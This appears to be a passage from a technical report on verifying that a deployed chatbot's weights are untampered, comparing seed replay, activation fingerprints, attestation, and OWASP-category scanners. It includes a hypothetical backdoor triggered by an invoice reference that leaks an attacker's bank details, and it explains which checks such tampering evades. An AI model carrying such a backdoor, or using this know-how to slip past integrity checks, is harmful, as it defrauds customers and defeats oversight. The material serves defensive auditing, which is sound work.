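*NanoZK* (2026) keeps the full proof but splits it by layer, so that many machines can work on it at once. The paper reports that each layer's proof is about 7 kilobytes for layers up to 768 values wide. Modern language models usually have layers at least 4,096 values wide.

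### Replaying answers with a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues have a less resource-intensive method for testers with a trusted copy of the weights. A serving program normally picks tokens using random numbers generated from a starting value, the seed. A tester who knows the seed can work out which token the clean model should have produced.

The method, Token-DiFR, applies to programs that add a random number to each token's score and choose the token with the highest total. In the refund example, the clean copy might give "30" a score of 9.0 and "60" a score of 4.0. If the seed produces 0.2 and 0.9, the totals are 9.2 and 4.9, so the model should answer "30". If the endpoint answered "60", its total is 4.3 below the highest. Rounding differences can change a token when two totals are almost equal, but they are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

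In the experiments, more than 98% of an honest provider's tokens matched the tester's exactly. On models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, the test could detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Smaller changes, such as storing the model's working memory at lower precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. On the 30-billion-parameter model, the standard version of the test couldn't reliably detect a slightly higher temperature when the tester had to allow for several types of GPU.

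The statistical tests described earlier compare overall patterns, so they can miss a narrow edit when most answers are normal. Token-DiFR can flag a single wrong answer. The tester can also choose which answers to check after the operator has sent them, so the operator can't use a clean copy just for the tests. If a backdoor misled a real customer, replaying that conversation would reveal it even if the tester could never have guessed the trigger, but someone would first have to pick that conversation out of the logs.

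The operator has little to do, because vLLM already lets users set a seed. The customer should choose the seed, because an operator who chose it could try many values until the clean model's answer to a short question happened to match the false one.

### Comparing internal values

Some methods compare the model's internal values, or activations, instead of its tokens. The operator sends a compressed fingerprint of these values with each answer, and the tester recomputes it by running the same text through a trusted copy of the model. TOPLOC makes its fingerprint from the 128 largest values in the final hidden layer. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's standard threshold misses small changes such as quantization. Their method, Activation-DiFR, shortens the activations by multiplying them by a random matrix. It detected 4-bit quantization from just two tokens and needed 25% to 75%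 less data than existing methods to reach the same accuracy.

Fingerprints work against an operator who wants to save money, because faking them requires running the correct model as well, which costs as much as serving it honestly. An attacker who wants customers to see the wrong refund deadline may not care about the cost. They can generate the answer with the altered weights, run it through a clean copy and send the clean copy's fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that such methods show only that a model could have processed the text, not that it generated it. Token-DiFR would catch this attacker, because the clean model would not have picked "60" with that seed.

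### Evidence that outsiders can check

Some of these methods require inside access, while others require only the operator's cooperation. The claim that nobody can detect tampering from outside overlooks this difference. An inspector needs inside access to hash files on a server or read a build machine's logs. With remote attestation or a cryptographic proof, the operator produces the evidence and a customer can check it remotely. A tester with only endpoint access can't compute the checksum of the server's weights from ordinary answers, but can verify it if the operator offers attestation. The tester in the opening example should therefore ask the operator what evidence it can provide before asking for a login.

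None of this evidence shows that the file was clean to begin with. If someone edited the weights before they were hashed, the inspector will still find the published hash 08f3 on the server, the processor will sign a report containing it, and a proof will confirm that the answer came from those weights. A replay against the published weights will also pass.

In this table, an independent reference means a checksum or a copy of the weights that the attacker couldn't change.

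| Method | What the operator opens or provides | What the tester compares | Tampering it can expose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing on the server | Access to every serving machine | Hash of the loaded file with an independent reference | Edit after publication, joint replacement, swap at serving | Minutes per server, repeated at every restart |
| Audit of keys, logs and build machines | Access to the build pipeline | Hashes, signatures and log entries from different steps | Edit before hashing, if the records survive | Skilled staff and access to confidential systems |
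| Training-transcript check | Training data, settings and checkpoints | Retrained segments with the saved checkpoints | Some edits before hashing | A share of the original training cost |
| Remote attestation | Suitable processors and inspectable serving software | Signed measurements and weight hash with expected values | Edit after publication, joint replacement, swap at serving | 3% to 15% of speed in a test on one GPU |
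| Cryptographic proof of inference | A commitment to the weights and a proof for each answer | The proof with the commitment, prompt and answer | Swap at serving; also edit after publication and joint replacement if the tester can recompute the commitment from an independent reference | About 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model normally |
| Token-DiFR | The seed, or the option to set it | Each token with the trusted copy's choice | Edit after publication, joint replacement or swap at serving, if it changes a checked answer | Running the trusted copy on each checked answer |
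| TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR | A fingerprint of the activations | The fingerprint with the trusted copy's | Swap at serving by an operator who wants to save money | Extra data with each answer, and running the trusted copy |

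## Claims that an external scan covers all ten OWASP categories

A security company may offer a scan that reports a result for each of the ten categories in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. Two of the categories concern tampered models, but none of the five products compared below checks the weights, and some of their makers say so openly. A customer who sees ten clean results could easily conclude that the weights have been checked.

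### The 2026 list and its numbers

OWASP (2026) published the current edition on August 3. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), which quotes the document at length, gives the entries in the order used here. So does SC Media, which produced its summary in partnership with the OWASP project. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, mistakenly swaps two entries, putting poisoning fourth and supply chain fifth.

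Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, supply chain moved from LLM03 to LLM04, and data and model poisoning moved from LLM04 to LLM05. "LLM04" therefore means poisoning in a report that uses the 2025 numbers and supply chain in one that uses the 2026 numbers. Testers can avoid confusion by including the year, as in LLM04:2026.

Both entries fell one place because excessive agency, the risk from an AI system with more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth to third. Their lower ranks don't mean that tampering has become less of a concern. A vote among practitioners counts for three quarters of the ranking. The rest comes from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Those databases can't include tampering that nobody noticed.

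OWASP is also cautious about low incident counts. Prompt injection (text that makes a model ignore its instructions) would have dropped off the list if incidents alone had decided the ranking. According to Invicti, OWASP attributes the low count to good defences rather than a smaller risk, and it kept prompt injection in first place.

The supply chain entry includes third-party models, adapters and other model files that an attacker tampers with or replaces. An edit after publication and a joint replacement both belong there. Poisoned training data belongs under poisoning, which now also includes subverted fine-tuning. An edit at a supplier before hashing could go under either entry, and OWASP noted in 2025 that the two overlap. Quietly serving a cheaper model doesn't fit neatly into either.

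The table shows how much of each entry a tester can check from the endpoint. One entry concerns embeddings and vector stores. Many chatbots look up relevant documents before they answer. To find them, they store each document as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, in a database called a vector store.

| 2026 entry | 2025 number | What endpoint tests can establish | What needs files, configuration or records |
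|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt injection | LLM01 | Whether particular injected instructions work | Which documents, images and tools the chatbot reads, and what it keeps in memory |
| LLM02 Sensitive information disclosure | LLM02 | Whether the chatbot reveals particular data | What confidential data it can reach |
| LLM03 Excessive agency | LLM06 | Whether it attempts an action it shouldn't | Its tools and permissions, and logs that show whether the action happened |
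| LLM04 Supply chain | LLM03 | Whether its answers differ from a trusted copy's | Model files, independent checksums, signatures and lists of software libraries |
| LLM05 Data and model poisoning | LLM04 | Harmful behaviour that the test prompts happen to trigger | Training data, fine-tuning records, checkpoints and weights |
| LLM06 Unbounded consumption | LLM10 | Whether limits stop very long or repeated requests | Spending caps and billing records |
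| LLM07 Misinformation | LLM09 | How often it gets questions with known answers wrong | What other systems do with its answers |
| LLM08 Hidden context exposure | LLM07, as system prompt leakage | Whether it reveals text that looks like hidden instructions | The real system prompt, tool descriptions and policy texts, to confirm the leak |
| LLM09 Vector and embedding weaknesses | LLM08 | Whether it reveals other customers' documents or obeys a planted one | The vector store and the settings that separate customers |
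| LLM10 Improper output handling | LLM05 | Whether it outputs code that a browser or terminal might run | The programs that receive its output |

Eight of the ten OWASP categories mostly concern what the application does, so a tester at the endpoint can observe failures directly. The other two, supply chain and poisoning, concern where the model came from and what happened to it before it was deployed, and the model's answers are only indirect evidence of that.

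### Four meanings of "covers"

A company that claims its scan covers data and model poisoning could mean any of four things.

- Findings carry the label. If the scan finds something relevant, the software files it under LLM05.
- A test exists. The product includes at least one test for the category, whether or not anybody runs it.
- The test ran on this target. It had the files, settings or access it needed and finished without errors.
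- The test would probably have found the flaw. If the chatbot's weights contained the kind of tampering the customer worries about, the test would usually have detected it.

Customers tend to need the fourth meaning. As with the trigger scanners described earlier, a clean result is good evidence only if the test usually detects the flaw.

The chance that a scan detects a flaw depends on the flaw rather than its OWASP category. Poisoning can give a model a false refund deadline or a backdoor with a secret trigger. A few questions about refunds would expose the false deadline but almost certainly miss the backdoor, so a single tick for poisoning doesn't show which of these flaws the scan can detect.

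### LLMSecTest and its blank rows

LLMSecTest is an early-stage open-source tool, funded by the German research ministry, that attacks a running chatbot and sorts the results by OWASP category. Version 0.4.1, from October 2026, uses the 2026 numbers and includes a test for each of the ten categories, so it covers them in the second sense.

The third sense depends on what the tester supplies. With nothing but the chatbot's address, four tests run: prompt injection, unbounded consumption, misinformation and improper output handling. The other six need extra material:

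- a real secret that the chatbot holds, for sensitive information disclosure
- an example of a privileged tool call, for excessive agency
- the system prompt, for hidden context exposure
- a planted document or a copy of the vector store, for vector and embedding weaknesses
- the application's code repository, for supply chain
- a model file, for data and model poisoning

The tester in the opening example could probably get the first few from the customer. The model file is harder to get, because another company may be serving the model.

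The documentation marks the supply chain and poisoning tests as white-box because they read files instead of querying the chatbot. The supply chain test reads the lists of software libraries that an application uses. It flags libraries without a fixed version and insecure download sources, and it can look up known vulnerabilities and write a bill of materials. This could find a dangerous library, but it wouldn't detect an attacker changing one of the chatbot's weights from 0.23 to 0.61, because the weights aren't in those lists.

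The poisoning test scans pickle files for suspicious instructions without loading them. This can find malicious code but not learned behaviour. The chatbot's weights are also in a safetensors file, which has no pickle instructions to scan. A tampered model can therefore pass both tests.

LLMSecTest makes it hard to mistake a missing test for a passed one. When a category lacks the material it needs, the tool marks the test as skipped and names the missing setting. If the chatbot stops responding partway through, the verdict is "INCOMPLETE". Each scan also records how many attacks the chatbot withstood, because otherwise a scan that attacked nothing would produce the same empty report as a scan of a well-defended chatbot.

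The documentation also describes the limits of the tests that do run. The excessive agency test checks the chatbot's output for the tool call. If the chatbot describes the action in prose instead, a clean row means "not observed rather than not vulnerable". The hidden context test checks for the system prompt but not for tool descriptions or retrieved policy texts, which the 2026 entry also includes.

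Findings can also be wrong. In version 0.4.0, the project withdrew three findings it had already published, one of which had been sent to another project's maintainers. A labelled finding needs to be checked by hand before it goes into a report.

### Other vendors' claims

Promptfoo's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes a setting that runs tests for the whole list and produces a report card. The page still used the 2025 numbering in September 2026, so its shorthand "owasp:llm:04" selects the poisoning tests.

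For the supply chain category, Promptfoo recommends running the same security tests on two versions of a model, or on models from two providers, and looking for differences in behaviour. It also offers a file scanner. The comparison is sensible before an upgrade, but a difference may reflect only the newer model's training. If both versions contain the same backdoor, the comparison may show no difference.

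For poisoning, the company acknowledges it "can't directly prevent" the attack but can help detect the effects. It suggests looking for unexpected biases and inconsistent answers, and its example configuration tests for harmful content, overreliance and made-up facts. Clean models have these problems too, so failing these tests doesn't show that anyone poisoned the data, and passing them is only weak evidence that nobody did unless the prompts come close to the attacker's subject or trigger.

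PromptArmor's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM* advertises "10 / 10" categories covered, also using the 2025 numbering. PromptArmor assesses the AI products a company buys from suppliers. Under supply chain, it reports where a supplier's models and training data come from. Under poisoning, it flags suppliers that train on user data by default. Training on user data does give attackers an extra way in, but the flag isn't evidence that anyone has used it. A supplier that never trains on user data could still be running a backdoored model that it downloaded.

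The claim to cover all ten categories may well be accurate in the first two senses, since the company describes some kind of assessment for each category, but it does not describe any test of the weights.

LLMArmor's *OWASP LLM Top 10 Coverage* claims less. It marks supply chain, poisoning and misinformation as out of scope because LLMArmor scans an application's source code, and code alone can't reveal them. It rates coverage of the other categories as "strong" or "partial". "Strong" means that the scanner uses two methods of analysis and looks for several patterns, and doesn't measure how many flaws it finds. The document also lists excessive agency as LLM08, which isn't its number in either the 2025 or the 2026 edition.

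Detectify's *OWASP LLM Top 10* is perhaps the most useful comparison, because the company sells exactly what the claim is about, a scan from outside. It lists coverage for only five of the 2025 entries, four of them partial, and puts poisoning outside the scope of such testing. For supply chain, it detects software components and known vulnerabilities in them. (The page contradicts itself on system prompt leakage, which it lists as partly covered in one place and out of scope in another.)

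Detectify also looks for AI tools that are open to the internet without a login. This could reveal a way for an intruder to reach the weights, but it doesn't show whether the weights are intact.

| Product | What it examines | Categories claimed | Supply chain check | Poisoning check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSecTest | A running chatbot, and files if supplied | All ten | Lists of software libraries | Code in pickle files |
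| Promptfoo | A running chatbot, and model files | All ten | Comparison of model versions; file scan | Prompts that look for bias and inconsistency |
| PromptArmor | Suppliers' AI products | All ten | Origin of models and training data | Whether the supplier trains on user data |
| LLMArmor | Source code | Seven of its ten rows, five partial | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Detectify | Websites, from outside | Five, four partial | Known software components | Out of scope |

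The companies disagree less than a reader would expect from their totals. LLMArmor says that supply chain coverage requires analyzing software dependencies, which it doesn't do. LLMSecTest does that analysis and claims to cover the category. Neither checks whether the weights match an independent checksum. None of the five pages gives a detection rate for tampered weights, so none supports a claim of coverage in the fourth sense.

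A vendor's connection with OWASP doesn't show that its scan covers all ten categories. Promptfoo mentions that OWASP lists it as a security solution, and an OWASP press release quotes a PromptArmor director supporting the project. OWASP describes its directory of such products as a guide to the market, which is different from testing what each product can detect.

### The case for reporting by category

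Reporting by category is still useful. A customer with reports from three testers can compare them row by row, and developers, auditors and managers can use the same names for the same problems. The 2026 edition has an appendix that maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, so a company can connect a finding to rules it already follows. A row for every category also shows which ones were not tested, provided the tester marks those rows honestly.

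It is honest to sell a tool with tests for all ten categories. Someone who has the model files, code and configuration can run the white-box tests and may find serious problems. But it is misleading for a company to claim that a scan covered all ten when the scanner had only the system's address.

OWASP did not design the Top 10 as a set of tests. It describes the list as a way to raise awareness of risks and has a separate standard for detailed controls. Each entry covers a broad family of problems, and there is no agreed number of tests after which a chatbot passes. For example, the 2025 entry on hidden context exposure covered leaked system prompts, and the 2026 entry adds tool descriptions and retrieved policy texts. A test that was adequate for the 2025 entry is therefore incomplete for the 2026 one, but the product shows the same tick for both.

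The list is also incomplete, because it covers only models that work as components of an application. Since December 2025, OWASP has had a separate list for agents that use tools, keep memories and act on their own. According to Invicti, OWASP says explicitly that neither list is complete without the other.

### What OWASP's testing guide and standard require

OWASP's more detailed documents support the view that checking model integrity requires inside access. Version 1 of its AI Testing Guide (OWASP, 2025), published on November 26, 2025, lists 32 tests in four groups: application, model, infrastructure and data. Prompt injection, leaked data and false answers are in the application group. Supply chain tampering and fine-tuning poisoning are in the infrastructure group, and runtime model poisoning and poisoned training sets are in the model group. A tester could run all 14 application tests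 without checking for any of these four problems.

According to OWASP, version 1.0 of the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) sets 191 requirements at three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, Level 2 for most systems in production, and Level 3 for critical infrastructure and other high-value targets.

*C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, a chapter of the standard in a version from April 2026, contains the main rules for model integrity. (The wording in the 1.0 release may differ.) Three of its Level 1 requirements would answer much of the customer's question:

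1. The company keeps an inventory of every model it has deployed, with a machine-readable bill of materials.
2. Authorized people sign all the model's parts, including the weights, configuration, tokenizer and adapters.
3. The system checks signatures and checksums when the company deploys a model and again when a server loads it, and it rejects files that are unsigned or don't match.

An outside tester can't confirm any of this from the chatbot's answers, but can ask the operator for a demonstration. On a test server, the operator changes one byte in a copy of model.safetensors and tries to load it. If the file loads, the third control doesn't work. If the file doesn't load, the tester has good evidence that the control works on that server, but still has to find out whether the production servers run the same software.

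Higher levels address some of the harder cases. Level 2 requires the company to repeat its safety tests on a quantized model before deploying it, which could expose attacks that appear only after quantization. At Level 3, the company checks the output of every fine-tuning stage before the next stage uses it. This check could catch an edit made between two stages, but not poisoned training data.

The chapter has separate rules for companies that rent a model from a provider, as the chatbot's owner may do. At Level 1, they record which provider, endpoint and model they use. At Level 2, they also log the exact model name that the provider returns, or record that it returned none. They also repeat their security tests for high-risk uses when the provider announces a change. These records help trace an honest change, but the model name is still only the provider's claim.

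Level 3 requires a system to stop, or somebody to approve its continued use, if the provider reveals too little to verify the model's identity. Few customers of a refund chatbot would need that, but the rule treats missing evidence as a problem in itself, whereas a clean row in a scan report treats it as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### A report on a backdoored chatbot

Suppose an attacker adds a backdoor to a company's chatbot by editing the model's weights before they are hashed, so the published checksum, 08f3, matches the tampered weights. The chatbot then gives out the attacker's bank details whenever a message contains the invoice reference "blue heron 7741". The attacker sends fake invoices with that reference to the company's customers, some of whom will ask the chatbot how to pay.

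The tester, who has only endpoint access, runs a scanner that produces a row for each category, including these two:

| Category | Findings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LLM04 Supply chain | 0 | Passed |
| LLM05 Data and model poisoning | 0 | Passed |

Both rows are misleading because they show only that a test exists or ran, not that it covered the category. The supply chain test needed a list of software libraries, which the tester didn't have, so it examined nothing. The poisoning test sent 400 prompts about bias, harmful requests and invented facts, but none of them contained the invoice reference.

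A manager who reads "Passed" has no way of knowing this. An accurate report on the same work could use the following wording.

From October 5 to October 16, 2026, the tester used the chatbot's network address and an ordinary customer's access key. The tester had no login to the operator's servers and did not have the model files, the system prompt, the list of software libraries or the training records. Supply chain (LLM04:2026) was not tested because the scanner's check needs the list of software libraries. Checking the model itself would need its files and a checksum or signature from an independent source. Data and model poisoning (LLM05:2026) was tested in part. The tester sent 400 prompts about bias, harmful requests and invented facts, read every answer, and found no signs of tampering. The tests would probably have revealed a change that affected many of these answers, but they would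 probably have missed a false answer on a narrow subject or a backdoor with an unusual trigger. They do not show which weights the chatbot runs or whether anyone has altered them.

The tester can add that, by the sampling calculation described earlier, 400 clean answers give 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.75% of similar prompts cause visible misbehaviour. The claim has to be limited to similar prompts because the sample didn't include others, such as questions about invoices. It also assumes that the chatbot treated the tester like any other customer.

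This report also misses the backdoor, but the customer learns from it that tampering with the weights hasn't been ruled out, and what the tester would need to investigate further.

Suppose the customer responds by getting the model files and the list of libraries from the operator. The scanner now runs both white-box tests. The libraries have no known vulnerabilities, the file scan finds no malicious code, and the checksum matches the one on the developer's website. All three results are correct, and the backdoor is still there. The supply chain entry should now read differently:

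> The tester partly checked the supply chain category (LLM04:2026). The software libraries on the operator's list have no known vulnerabilities. The checksum of model.safetensors, 08f3, matches the one the customer copied from the developer's website in June, so the file has not changed since the developer computed that checksum. The tester could not check what happened to the weights before then, or whether the chatbot's servers load this file.

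The poisoning entry needs only one more sentence, explaining that a scan of the model files found no malicious code and that such scans don't detect behaviour learned in training. If the tester also runs a scanner for backdoor triggers, the report should include its name and the kinds of trigger it can find.

The summary on the first page has to match the careful wording inside the report, because many people will read only the summary, and "10 of 10 categories covered" would mislead them. The tester can list each category as tested, partly tested or not tested, and put the sentence about the model weights directly underneath, since the customer asked about the weights.
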